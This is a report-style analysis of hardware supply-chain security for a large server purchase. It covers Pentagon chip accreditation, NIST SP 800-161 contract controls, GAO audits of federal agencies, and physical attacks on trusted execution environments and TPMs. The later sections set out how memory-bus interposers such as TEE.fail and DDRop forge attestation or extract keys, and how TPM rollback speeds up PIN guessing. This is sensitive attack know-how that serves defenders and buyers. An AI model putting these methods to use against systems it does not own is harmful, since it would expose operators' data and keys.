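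The time between reviews also matters. The Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024) requires DMEA to review its accreditations every year. If a plant stops following its procedures at a random moment, the next review will be six months away on average. With a three-year certificate and no checks in between, it would be 18 months away on average.

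Subcontractors create gaps in assurance that a supplier's certificate does not show. An accredited designer might license a ready-made circuit block from a company that nobody has audited, or send finished wafers to an unaccredited packaging plant. In the GPS project, confidentiality agreements kept some licensed blocks out of the design files the government received, so its reviewers could not fully rebuild and check the chip. The problem is larger for servers, because an OEM's certificate may provide little information about the dozens of companies that made the parts.

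Clearances make it harder for a spy to get a job at the plant, but an employee could still turn dishonest later. Coleman's panel concluded that it is reasonable to assume cleared staff have not sabotaged production, but "impossible to prove". A corrupt insider could also follow every documented procedure while an auditor is present.

### Trusting people or trusting data

The Pentagon has spent years debating whether to rely on accredited suppliers or to buy from ordinary commercial plants and check the evidence they produce. It called the second approach *microelectronics quantifiable assurance*. Coleman's panel of 27 experts from government, industry and universities described the choice as one between trusting humans and trusting data.

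Modern chip plants already record a lot of data to keep their defect rates low. An independent reviewer could search those records for signs of tampering. An unexplained delay might mean someone had time to alter a batch, and a batch that went through different steps from its neighbors would need an explanation. The number of wafers produced could show that a foundry had made extra chips to sell on the side. Reviewers can also check the design for hidden circuits before manufacture.

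A pilot project tried this on three military chips, two made by Intel and one by GlobalFoundries. The design teams and foundries delivered the data the government asked for, and they were already collecting all of it except country of origin. The reviewers found inconsistencies and previously undetected vulnerabilities. However, the pilot tested only the lowest of the planned assurance levels and left out packaging. The companies compiled much of the data by hand in different formats, and their reluctance to share trade secrets was a major obstacle.

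The case for checking data is strongest where the accredited list is weakest. It suits the newest, most automated plants, and it could follow a chip from design onward. Most of the Pentagon's chips are ordinary commercial products that don't come through accredited suppliers anyway. The panel also thought that security spending had concentrated on the wrong stages. It rated the risk that someone would alter a custom chip as follows:

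| Stage | Risk of alteration |
|---|---|
| Design | High |
| Checking the design | Medium to high |
| Making masks and wafers | Medium to low |
| Packaging | High |
| Testing | High |
| Loading settings and software | High |

These ratings are expert judgments, not counts of known attacks. The panel reasoned that an advanced foundry measures its wafers so closely that a change would be extremely hard to hide. DMEA accredits design, packaging and test companies as well as foundries, so the table supports shifting effort among suppliers more than it supports abandoning accreditation.

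Supporters of accreditation can argue that cleared staff and premises are meant to keep uncleared engineers from reading classified designs, which a review of production data does not do. The program also guarantees that the Pentagon can get small orders and older chips that commercial plants may not want to make. Reviewing production data would add little at older plants with little automation, because they produce too little of it.

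The two sides disagree most about tampering. According to DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program*, trusted sources prevent both accidental and deliberate modification. Coleman's panel concluded that the Trusted Foundry mainly protects secrets and relies on good commercial practice to keep the chips sound, without checking that it does. The panel's view seems better supported for wafer production, because clearances and custody logs restrict who can reach a wafer but do not test what is on it. These controls still make tampering harder, so DMEA's claim has some basis but is overstated.

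Checking data also requires trusting the foundry, which produces the records and could falsify them. The panel rejected the word "quantifiable" because nobody can put a number on assurance. It recommended using both approaches, with accredited suppliers for classified work and data checks to detect tampering. Several panelists worked for companies, including Intel and Qualcomm, that could gain from more commercial purchasing, but the government members joined the consensus.

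### The policy in force in 2026

The Pentagon's rules still put accredited suppliers first for custom chips. The 2024 instruction requires custom chips for the Pentagon's most important systems to come from a DMEA-accredited supplier. If none is available, the head of the military service or agency concerned must approve another source after weighing the risks. The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) repeats that preference. For the department's chip needs in general, it permits accredited suppliers, "evidence-based assurance" (a new term that no longer implies a numerical measure) or another approved method, alone or in combination.

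Detailed instructions have come slowly. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense’s Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) found that the department had missed a January 2021 legal deadline for supply chain security standards. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* shows that two reports on custom chips did not appear until August 25, 2026, after the guidance on programmable chips. One catalogs threats in 18 categories, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*, and the other covers the first of three assurance levels.

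According to Rambus, which sells chip security technology, the new guidance combines the two approaches. Programs must use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver, and should add their own checks unless accredited suppliers do all the work from design to delivery. The guidance mainly concerns single chips, not packages that combine several, and it excludes firmware. It would therefore need considerable adaptation to cover an AI GPU.

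These rules don't require a private company buying 1,000 servers to do anything, and the company can't demand a foundry's production records. But it can ask the OEM for a third-party ISO/IEC 20243 certificate that covers the factory and product line in the order, and for the right to send its own auditor.

### Do accredited suppliers deliver fewer compromised parts?

No public study seems to have answered this. The Inspector General examined whether the Pentagon was ready to change its purchasing method, and Coleman's panel compared the methods by their design. Neither reported how often accredited and other suppliers had delivered altered chips. Yet the Pentagon had told the Inspector General that it could not plan a transition until the data-based method was "proven" to protect chips at least as well as the Trusted Foundry. A congressional committee objected that this standard might be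 impossible to meet because any security model is so difficult to prove.

Directly comparing how often chips from accredited and other suppliers are compromised would require a very large sample. Suppose one in 10,000 chips from accredited suppliers is compromised, and two in 10,000 from everyone else. Researchers would have to examine about 235,000 chips from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Finding a hidden circuit can require destroying the chip. Accredited suppliers also make many specialized military parts that have no commercial equivalent to compare them with.

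A more practical experiment would be to plant altered chips or forged custody records, with management's permission, and count how many each supplier's staff catch. That would test the controls much as the Los Alamos team tested seals, and it would give buyers a detection rate to consider alongside the certificate.

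## How do buyers put NIST SP 800-161 into practice?

Accreditation covers one supplier at a time, but an order for 1,000 servers involves dozens of companies, many of which hold no certificate. The buyer has to decide which of them to examine and what to demand from each. *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022), better known as NIST SP 800-161, explains how to organize that work. Cybersecurity supply chain risk management (C-SCRM) is the practice of finding and reducing risks that come through suppliers.

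NIST issued the first version of SP 800-161 in 2015 and the current one, Revision 1, in 2022. A November 2024 update corrected numbering errors and clarified the advice on software bills of materials.

### From a strategy to a plan for one system

The guidance divides an organization into three levels, each with its own documents.

| Level | Who works at it | What they write | What it might contain for the server order |
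|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Senior executives | A strategy, a policy and an outline of how to carry them out | No server joins the network until it passes a check against its factory record |
| Mission and business process | Managers of one line of business, such as AI computing | A strategy and policy adapted to that business | A list of critical suppliers, and terms for every server contract |
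| Operational | The team that runs a particular system | A plan for that system | The tests for these 1,000 servers, and the person who can reject one |

The operational plan is the most relevant to hardware. NIST's template has space for the system's inventory, its connections to other systems, the details of each security control and the people responsible. NIST's *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management* page lists SP 800-18 Revision 2, a June 2026 guide to security, privacy and C-SCRM plans.

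Smaller buyers can start with SP 1326, a quick-start guide to the minimum research a buyer should do before choosing a supplier. NIST (2026) published the final version in July 2026. Since December 2025, NIST has also offered a fillable version of SP 800-161's questionnaire for deciding how closely to assess a supplier.

No buyer can examine every supplier closely, so the managers at the middle level have to decide which ones are critical. They can start with the harm they most want to avoid, work back to the parts that could cause it, and find out who makes or handles those parts. The result may be very different from a ranking by price. A BMC costs a tiny fraction of what a GPU does, but whoever controls its firmware can control the server. The integrator that racks the order may charge little, but its staff can open every machine. A company that supplies mounting rails needs hardly any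 scrutiny, even if the buyer spends more on rails than on BMCs.

### Turning controls into contract terms

NIST calls security measures *controls*, which are short requirements with a code and a name. SP 800-161 covers 20 families of controls and explains how they apply to suppliers. One family, with the prefix SR, deals only with the supply chain. It includes controls on provenance (SR-4), tamper resistance and detection (SR-9), inspection (SR-10) and component authenticity (SR-11).

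Most of these controls can't go straight into a contract because NIST leaves blanks for the organization to fill in. Under SR-10, for example, an organization inspects certain components for tampering, but it chooses the components and decides whether to inspect them at random, on a schedule or when something looks wrong. A buyer who copies the control and leaves the blanks vague has promised almost nothing. For the server order, the buyer could fill them in as follows:

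| Control | Contract term | Test | Grounds for rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR-4, provenance | The OEM signs a parts list with serial numbers for each server, and anyone who later changes a server documents the change | Compare every server with its list and the documented changes | A difference that nobody can explain |
| SR-9, tamper resistance and detection | The integrator locks the firmware settings, clears the chassis-intrusion record and sends the seal numbers separately | Check the seals before unpacking and read the intrusion record at first start | A wrong seal, or a cover that someone opened in transit |
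| SR-10, inspection | The buyer may open any server without losing the warranty, and the OEM supplies photographs of the correct board | Open 20 servers that the buyer picks at random, plus any with a gap in custody | A component that the photographs don't show |
| SR-11, component authenticity | Every part, including spares, comes from its maker or an authorized distributor | Challenge the parts that have keys, and ask makers about the serial numbers of a sample of the rest | A failed challenge, or a number the maker sold to someone else |

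The number 20 is only an example. The buyer should wait until the servers arrive to choose which ones to open, because an integrator who knew in advance could make sure that those were clean.

The contract should also attach consequences to the tests. It could start the payment period when a server passes, because a buyer who owes payment on delivery and finds a problem two weeks later has to argue for a refund. It should also bind the integrator and any reseller to the same terms, because an OEM can't promise much about a server that another company has rebuilt. Another control in the family, SR-8, covers agreements to notify the buyer about a compromise. Without such an agreement, a memory maker that discovers a theft from its warehouse may tell only its direct customers.

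All of this has to happen before the buyer places the order, because an OEM that did not record the serial numbers during assembly can't produce a reliable factory list afterward.

Federal agencies start from a standard set of controls, called a *baseline*, which depends on whether a failure of the system would do low, moderate or high harm. All three baselines include inspection and component authenticity. Only the high baseline includes tamper resistance, according to grokify's *SR*, an online copy of NIST's control text. None of the baselines includes provenance, so an agency could meet its baseline without asking for a factory parts list. An agency may add provenance, and probably should for AI servers.

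### A risk score that contradicts its own label

Buyers can use the framework in SP 800-161 to decide which threats justify the cost of these terms. They multiply the impact of a threat by its likelihood and compare the result with the level of risk their organization will accept. The framework's six worked scenarios include counterfeit telecommunications parts and a supplier under a foreign government's control.

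SP 1800-34, NIST's guide to its laboratory trial of factory certificates, applies the same method to an example threat. Its risk table gives an impact of 30% and a likelihood of 40%, rates the resulting risk as high, and sets the acceptable level at under 25%. But

0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12

so the score is 12%, less than half the limit. By the table's own arithmetic, the organization should accept the risk and do nothing. With an impact of 30%, the likelihood would have to reach 83% before the score hit the limit.

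The explanation may be that somebody compared each figure with 25% separately, since both are above it. The product of two percentages below 100% is always smaller than either, so a limit that seems strict for one factor can be very lenient for the product. A risk with 49% for both factors would still pass. The simplest fix is to set the limit for the product itself. An organization that considers this example unacceptable needs a limit below 12%.

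Even with a corrected limit, an impact of 30% means little until somebody says what it is 30% of. Suppose it is 30% of the company's annual revenue of $500 million. An attack would then cost $150 million, and a 40% chance of one each year gives an expected annual loss of $60 million. If opening and inspecting some servers cut the likelihood from 40% to 30%, the expected annual loss would fall by $15 million, enough to pay for a lot of inspection.

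However, nobody knows how often attackers alter servers in transit to a company like this one. If the true likelihood were 0.4% instead of 40%, the same inspection would save only $150,000 a year. A buyer can't use the score to decide whether the program is worth its cost when the most important input, the likelihood, could be wrong by a factor of 100.

The score is more useful for comparing two measures against the same threat. If inspection prevents a quarter of attacks and sealed crates prevent a tenth, inspection is two and a half times as effective, whether attacks are common or rare. Writing the figures down also exposes assumptions that a colleague can challenge, which a label such as "high" would hide.

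Multiplying likelihood by impact also gives the same score, 12%, to a 40% chance of losing 30% of revenue and a 12% chance of losing all of it, although the second could destroy the company. Buyers should record impact and likelihood separately, preferably as ranges, and closely examine any threat with a catastrophic impact even if its score is low. SP 800-161 treats quantitative risk analysis as an advanced practice for organizations that already have the basics in place, which seems sensible given how little data most buyers have.

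### Who has to follow it, and what federal buyers must exclude

NIST wrote SP 800-161 for federal agencies under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, and it is consistent with the White House budget office's main policy on managing information. It does not automatically apply to national security systems, which have their own authorities. Use is voluntary for everyone else, so a private company buying 1,000 servers has no duty to follow it. An OEM must follow it only if a customer's contract requires it.

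Other federal procurement rules are binding, and they mostly concern *whom* the government buys from. Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, a council of agencies can recommend banning a supplier or product. The Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence may then issue an order for the systems under their authority. *Implementation of Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) Orders* (2023), an interim rule published in the Federal Register, brought these orders into federal contracts. Contractors must check for new orders at least every three months, according to *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

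The first order came in September 2025, when the Director of National Intelligence excluded Acronis, a maker of backup and security software, from intelligence agencies' systems. *DHS Extends Acronis Exclusion and Removal to Civilian Agencies* (2026), another Wiley alert, describes a second order, from the Department of Homeland Security. It bars civilian agencies from buying Acronis products and gives them 180 days from July 31, 2026, to remove any they have. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception, but the public notice appeared on October 30, a month after that period ended.

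Although Acronis sells software, the order could affect a server purchase. It covers products that reach an agency through resellers, so a reseller who bundles Acronis backup software with the servers would break the ban. The law also allows orders against hardware.

The government is also rewriting its general procurement rules. *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* (Cassidy, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2026 proposal that would gather the supply-chain bans into one contract clause. Contractors who found a banned product would have 72 hours to report it. Before certifying that they had none, they would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" of information they already have. They would not need an internal or outside audit, and Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council Releases Multiple RFO Proposed Rules* adds that they would not have to gather information from anyone else.

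This standard keeps costs down for small contractors, but it discourages them from collecting hardware bills of materials. A reseller that collects one for every server has a long list to search and may find a banned part. If it never asks for them, it has little to search and can still certify honestly.

Chips will be harder to check this way. From December 23, 2027, a separate law will restrict federal purchases of products that contain semiconductors from certain Chinese companies, including the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. JD Supra's *FAR Council Proposes Rule Restricting Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* summarizes a February 2026 proposal that would require contractors to inquire into their supply chains and either certify that they comply or disclose the chips. Contractors who disclosed promptly and accurately would get some legal protection. A memory module can carry one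 company's label and another company's chips, so an honest seller may not know whose chips are in it without asking the module's maker.

### What auditors found in federal agencies

The best evidence on how agencies use the guidance comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Its 2020 report *Federal Agencies Need to Take Urgent Action to Manage Supply Chain Risks* compared the policies and procedures of 23 civilian agencies with seven basic practices from NIST guidance that included the original SP 800-161.

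| Practice | Agencies that had it fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive oversight | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Agency-wide strategy | 1 | 4 | 18 |
| A way to identify and document supply chains | 3 | 1 | 19 |
| Agency-wide risk assessments | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Reviews of potential suppliers | 6 | 0 | 17 |
| Requirements for suppliers | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Procedures to detect counterfeit or compromised products before use | 3 | 0 | 20 |

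The auditors checked whether each of 23 agencies had implemented seven practices. Of the 161 results, 16 (about 10%) showed a practice fully in place, and the auditors made one recommendation for each of the other 145. Fourteen agencies had not implemented any of the seven practices.

Agencies most often blamed a lack of federal guidance, and several were waiting for the council that recommends exclusion orders to issue it. GAO did not accept this explanation, because NIST had published its guidance in 2015 and the White House budget office had required agencies to manage these risks since 2016. Seventeen agencies agreed with all of GAO's recommendations.

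By May 2021, five months after the report, only six of the 23 agencies had sent GAO an update, and none had carried out all its recommendations. The Defense Department, which the 2020 audit did not cover, did better. GAO's *DOD Needs to Fully Implement Foundational Practices to Manage Supply Chain Risks* (2023) found that the department had fully implemented four of the seven practices and had partly implemented the other three, which cover strategy, supplier reviews and the detection of counterfeits.

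GAO's later *Cybersecurity High-Risk Update* reported that 170 of 396 recommendations were still open in May 2024. These covered all of cybersecurity strategy and oversight, including staffing, so the count doesn't show how many of the 23 agencies now check their hardware.

The most recent audit, GAO's *OMB Action Needed to Ensure Agencies Secure Their Networked Devices* (2026), examined whether 22 civilian agencies had listed their networked equipment, such as building controls and laboratory instruments. The lists were due in September 2024. Two years later, 15 agencies had one, 11 were keeping it up to date and 10 had included all the required details. Seven had done all three. The audit was not about servers, and agencies may well keep better records of them. But an agency needs a list of its devices before it can compare them with what their makers built.

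### Paperwork or tested hardware?

Critics argue that this approach produces documents instead of tested equipment. An organization can write the strategy, policy and plan, send every supplier a questionnaire and file the answers without anyone physically inspecting a server. Vought made a similar complaint about the government's software requirements in his memo.

GAO's method lends the critics some support. Six of its seven practices concern management or suppliers. For the seventh, detecting counterfeits, an agency passed if it had developed procedures. The auditors did not test whether staff could detect a counterfeit, so the procedures may not have worked even at the three agencies that passed. The "reasonable inquiry" standard has the same weakness, since a contractor can meet it by checking records it already has.

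Defenders of the guidance can reply that testing depends on the paperwork. A buyer can't compare a server with a factory list unless the contract required one, and may not be able to open the case without voiding the warranty. Buyers also have to choose which parts to test, because examining all 50,000 is impractical. GAO makes a similar argument, warning that agencies can't reduce these risks without reasonable visibility into their supply chains. SP 800-161 also includes inspection and authenticity controls, and SP 1800-34 shows buyers how to carry out some of the electronic checks.

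The documents are necessary, as their defenders say, but the critics better explain what goes wrong. An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that a plan exists, whereas testing whether it catches altered servers takes equipment, skilled staff and some deliberately altered servers. Organizations under pressure to show progress therefore tend to write plans without testing them.

SP 800-161 recommends that organizations measure their performance, and a buyer can choose measures that require more than paperwork. For the server order, these could include the share of servers that staff compared with a factory list, the number they opened, and the number they rejected and why. If staff accept all 1,000 servers without a query, the order may have been flawless, or the checks may have been too weak to find anything. To test the checks, the buyer could swap a memory module in one server before the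 receiving team tests it and see whether anyone notices.

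## What physical tampering does attestation miss?

A receiving team can notice a swapped memory module because software reads the module's serial number, but many other physical changes leave nothing for software to read. Attestation covers a part only if that part holds a key, or if another part that holds a key measures it. In a modern server, the covered parts can include the processors, the TPM, the BMC, the GPUs, and some drives and network cards. Attestation doesn't cover the wires between those parts, most of the small components on the board, or anything an attacker adds.

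### Changes that leave every answer correct

A server's firmware finds a new PCIe card because the card responds when the firmware searches for devices. A chip that only reads the signals on a wire never responds, so it doesn't appear in the inventory.

Altered wiring can be just as hard to detect. Board makers use some resistors to select options, such as whether a flash chip accepts new data. Moving such a resistor could make the chip writable, but its contents would still match the manifest until someone changed them. Attestation reveals such a change only if a signed report includes the setting, as Caliptra's certificates include the debug flag.

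An interposer on the connection between the BMC and a GPU can also pass the BMC's nonce to the GPU and return the signature unchanged. The signature is valid because the real GPU made it, so the check proves that the BMC can reach a genuine GPU but doesn't detect the interposer. Afterward, the interposer can read or alter any unencrypted traffic between the two chips.

A part with no root of trust can do damage by giving false information about itself. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) demonstrated this with a memory module that made the processor use two addresses for the same place in memory, so an attacker could reach protected data through the second. The attack cost about $10, needed access to the module only once and broke the attestation of SEV-SNP, AMD's system for protecting virtual machines. AMD has since added a check for duplicate addresses, and Intel's equivalent systems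 have one too.

A genuine chip with a malicious design also passes attestation.

### How TEE.fail defeated memory encryption

The best-documented interposer attacks target *trusted execution environments* (TEEs). A TEE encrypts the memory of a program or virtual machine so that whoever runs the server can't read it, and the processor signs an attestation report on the code inside. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that a TEE lets the customer keep control of the data while the cloud provider controls the chip. Intel's SGX protects individual programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect virtual machines.

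In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company announced an attack that works against all three. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, assumes an adversary who can fit an interposer between the processor and a memory module and can also modify the operating system. The interposer captures traffic on only one of the server's 16 or more memory channels, so the adversary has to use the operating system to place the data they want on that channel.

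Lee, Jung and colleagues had already spied on this connection in 2020. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, they watched which memory addresses a protected program used and inferred what it was doing. They put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, and argue that a hobbyist could do the same.

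The interposer sees only encrypted data, called ciphertext, and the researchers did not break the cipher. They exploited the fact that the processor encrypts memory in a predictable way:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

While the encryption key stays the same, writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer who knows which ciphertext corresponds to which value can recognize that value when it recurs. The researchers used these repetitions to work out secret signing keys while the processor was using them. This contradicted TEE designers' assumption that encryption was enough to protect data outside the processor.

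Chuang and colleagues tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon Scalable processors and AMD's Zen 5 server processors. On the Intel processors, they extracted the Provisioning Certification Key. Intel certifies this key for each machine, and the machine uses it to certify its attestation keys. The researchers then certified their own attestation keys and signed false SGX and TDX reports, which they could send from any computer. The extracted key came from a machine that Intel's service rated as fully up to date, so a verifier would have seen a valid certificate chain and no warning.

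The AMD result was narrower. The researchers recovered signing keys that OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, was using inside a protected virtual machine, but they did not report extracting the key that the security processor inside AMD's chip uses to sign attestation reports. AMD's newest processors can hide ciphertext from the host's software, but this doesn't hide the signals on the wires.

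The attack also undermined NVIDIA's GPU attestation, although the researchers did not take any key from a GPU. A customer who uses a GPU for confidential computing needs one report on the GPU and another on the virtual machine that controls it. The researchers forged the virtual machine's report and presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They then ran a chatbot interface and a tool for hosting programming notebooks without any TEE protection, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation. A genuine GPU report therefore gives little assurance if the virtual machine's report is false, because the customer can't tell which server the GPU is in.

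Revoking the stolen Intel key would not have fully solved the problem. In a test on Secret, a blockchain network that uses SGX to keep contracts private, the researchers extracted one computer's private key directly from protected memory, without using the attestation keys. With that private key, they could get the master key for the entire network.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and DDRop

TEE.fail extended WireTap, an earlier attack by the Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers, to newer memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap also used a passive interposer, which only reads signals, to extract an SGX attestation key.

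Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used an active interposer, which changes signals. The interposer redirected the processor's memory requests so that two addresses led to the same memory location, much as BadRAM had done. A check for duplicate addresses at startup can't rule out this attack, because an active interposer can pass signals unchanged until the check is over. According to KU Leuven, the attack leaves no trace.

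In September 2026, some of the same researchers described an attack on newer servers in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). They built an interposer that drops some of the processor's writes to memory. When the processor later reads one of the affected addresses, it gets the old data, which still decrypts correctly. The processor can't detect the missing write because memory encryption in current server TEEs does not provide *freshness*, meaning proof that data is the latest version.

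With DDRop, the researchers changed the records that TDX keeps about each virtual machine. They started their own virtual machine and replaced its recorded measurement with that of legitimate software. The processor then signed a report containing the false measurement. Unlike TEE.fail, this forgery needs no stolen key, so a verifier can't stop it by revoking one. In another test, the researchers switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which let them read its memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working, and afterward they restored the original records so that the victim's attestation looked normal. A stronger TDX memory-protection setting would block the debug-mode attack but not the forged measurement.

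| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2025 | 2025 | 2025 | 2026 |
| What the interposer does | Reads data | Redirects requests | Reads data | Drops writes |
| Memory generation | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 | DDR5 |
| Reported cost | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | $159 in parts |
| Systems affected | SGX | SGX and SEV-SNP | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP |
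| Assumption that fails | Encrypted data reveals nothing useful | Each address leads to a separate place | Encrypted data reveals nothing useful | Data in memory is current |

DDRop is the most relevant of the four to a server delivery. Earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky laboratory equipment and slowed the memory, which a buyer might notice in the server's reported memory speed. DDRop's interposer is a small circuit board that works at full speed and takes minutes to install. De Meulemeester and colleagues list tampering in transit as one way to plant it, either as a separate device or as part of a modified memory module.

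According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the attacker needs control of the server, including its most privileged software, as well as the interposer. A buyer who installs verified firmware and a clean operating system denies the attacker that control at first. But someone who breaks into the server over the network a year later could use an interposer that was already planted, without visiting the data center.

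### Are physical attacks out of scope?

The chip makers do not dispute that these attacks work. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no fix for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP was not designed to resist physical attacks. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025) and lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 server processors as affected. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't correct the memory encryption in existing processors.

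Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, defend leaving physical attacks out of the design and argue that TEE.fail and similar attacks confirm that decision. In their account, a customer has to trust the company that physically hosts the server not to attack the hardware, but does not have to trust the software that company runs. There is also a practical case for the exclusion, because a cloud company can guard a building, whereas adding freshness to a terabyte of memory would require new hardware and slow the server down.

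Critics object that makers sell confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider, whose employees can open the servers. Some blockchain networks accept any computer in the world that produces a valid report, so the computer's operator may well be the attacker. Asad and colleagues also describe physical attacks as needing specialized equipment, which is a weaker defense now that the parts for one such attack cost $159.

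The exclusion is particularly ill-suited to servers in transit. Asad and colleagues say a customer need not trust technicians who handle a switched-off server. An attacker would fit an interposer while the server is switched off in a truck, but the interposer does its damage after the buyer turns the server on. The makers' threat model therefore excludes the attack, even though it covers the person who installs the interposer. A buyer can reasonably accept the exclusion for servers in a guarded data center, but should not assume that a TEE protects against tampering on the way there.

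### Interposers around the TPM

A separate TPM chip has exposed connections of its own. *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier demonstrations in which attackers read secrets on the wires between the TPM and the processor, or reset the TPM. If an attacker resets the TPM without restarting the server, altered software already running can fill the empty registers with the hashes of clean code. The TPM then uses its genuine key to sign a report of a clean start. This works because attestation wrongly assumes that the TPM and the processor always restart together.

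Many computers now avoid this by running the TPM's functions inside the processor, where the connection is much harder to reach. These TPMs still need storage that keeps data when the power is off, and they normally use the external flash chip that holds the firmware. They encrypt the data, but an attacker can copy it and put the old copy back later.

To prevent this, newer flash chips contain a counter that can only go up. The processor uses it to check that the stored data is the latest version, and the two chips authenticate their messages with a shared key. Werling and colleagues found two serious flaws. Flash chips from Winbond, which has more than a quarter of the market, leaked the key when the researchers disturbed the chips' power supply. AMD's processors did not confirm that the counter had gone up, so an interposer could block the update unnoticed. Two AMD desktops lacked these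 counters, so the researchers could restore an old copy of the data without using either flaw.

They used the flaws to guess PINs on locked laptops. A TPM normally slows guessing to one attempt every ten minutes after 32 failures, so trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs takes about 69 days:

10,000 × 10 minutes ≈ 69 days

The researchers repeatedly restored an old copy of the TPM's data, which erased the record of failed attempts and cut the guessing time to 40 hours. On another laptop, they cut the time to try every six-digit disk-encryption PIN from 19 years to 20 days.

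The team tested laptops and desktops, so the results are only indirect evidence about servers. The results still matter to a server buyer because the same counters protect firmware settings, including whether secure boot is on. An attacker who restored old data might bring back a weaker setting, although attestation would reveal this if the verifier compared that setting with a reference value.

None of the companies that Werling and colleagues contacted committed to fixing the underlying flaws. Microsoft raised its recommended minimum for Windows login PINs from four digits to six. At the speed the researchers achieved in their four-digit test, cracking a six-digit PIN would take up to about 168 days.

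### Protecting the connections and the silicon

If chips encrypted and authenticated everything they sent each other, an interposer could block messages but could not read them or alter them undetected. This protection is becoming practical for GPUs and network cards. AMD's *Protecting the Public Sector with Confidential Computing* (2026) describes Trusted IO, which extends a virtual machine's protection to these devices through a standard called TDISP. An attacker who used an interposer to relay a GPU's genuine attestation responses would then gain much less, because the interposer could not read the data that followed.

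Memory is harder to protect. An ordinary module can't hold a key, so the processor has to provide all the protection. Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, which prevented the repetitions that TEE.fail exploits. But it protected only 512 megabytes, whereas the server version supports up to a terabyte. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, notes that Intel discontinued the older version partly because of its effect on performance, and doesn't realistically expect a robust hardware fix in 2026. The flash counters failed despite using authentication, so any new design that relies on it could fail too.

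Engineers can also remove the exposed wires by putting more functions in one package. Moving the TPM into the processor does this, though it leaves the flash outside. Placing memory in the processor's package would make bus interposers far harder to fit. De Meulemeester and Wilke point out that this limits the amount of memory and makes it inflexible, since the server's owner can't add more or replace a faulty module.

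Tamper-resistant silicon protects the chip itself. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, a press release from November 2026, announces a version of AMD's Versal chips with a second piece of silicon bonded to the back. Sensors in this layer detect attacks, and the chip won't start if someone has damaged or removed the layer. AMD expects to ship samples in the second half of 2027 and begin production in the first half of 2028. Versal chips are programmable processors for uses such as networking and defense, not the main processors in servers. The shield is also designed for attacks on the silicon, which an interposer on the board doesn't touch.

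### Vouching for the place as well as the chip

Since nobody can fix the memory encryption in existing servers, some researchers propose checking who controls the building. Sakurai designed TEE Anchor to let an organization vouch for the machines it guards. Every processor with a TEE has a unique chip identifier, which appears in the attestation report or in a certificate from the chip's maker. When the organization installs a server, it checks the report or certificate and signs its own certificate containing the identifier. A customer's software later runs the normal attestation, extracts the identifier and compares it with the one in the organization's certificate.

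An attacker with a compromised server at home could copy the organization's certificate, but their processor would have a different identifier. Even a key stolen with TEE.fail would not help, because Intel's certificate ties that key to the chip it came from. The extra check took about five milliseconds in a prototype on rented Intel cloud servers. Sakurai tested the AMD version with existing reports and the Arm version with an emulator, because suitable Arm hardware wasn't available.

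Several other schemes offer a similar endorsement.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | Any organization that runs the machine | Customers must trust its physical security and purchasing |
| Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel processors only |
| Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | AMD processors only, and apparently not open to other organizations |
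| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a TPM | Inherits the TPM's weaknesses, and takes 300 to 550 milliseconds per TPM report |
| Proof of Cloud | Several independent organizations with a shared register | Costly registration, which can include a site visit, and a majority vote |

Sakurai's comparison naturally emphasizes the advantages of TEE Anchor. Proof of Cloud's site visits are expensive, but they give customers evidence from someone other than the operator. With TEE Anchor, a careless or dishonest organization can endorse a machine that is not physically secure.

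TEE Anchor's certificate is also tied to a chip, not a location. If a thief carries a server out of the data center, the certificate still matches until the organization revokes it. The scheme assumes attackers can't reach the organization's machines, and Sakurai explicitly excludes hardware compromised in the supply chain.

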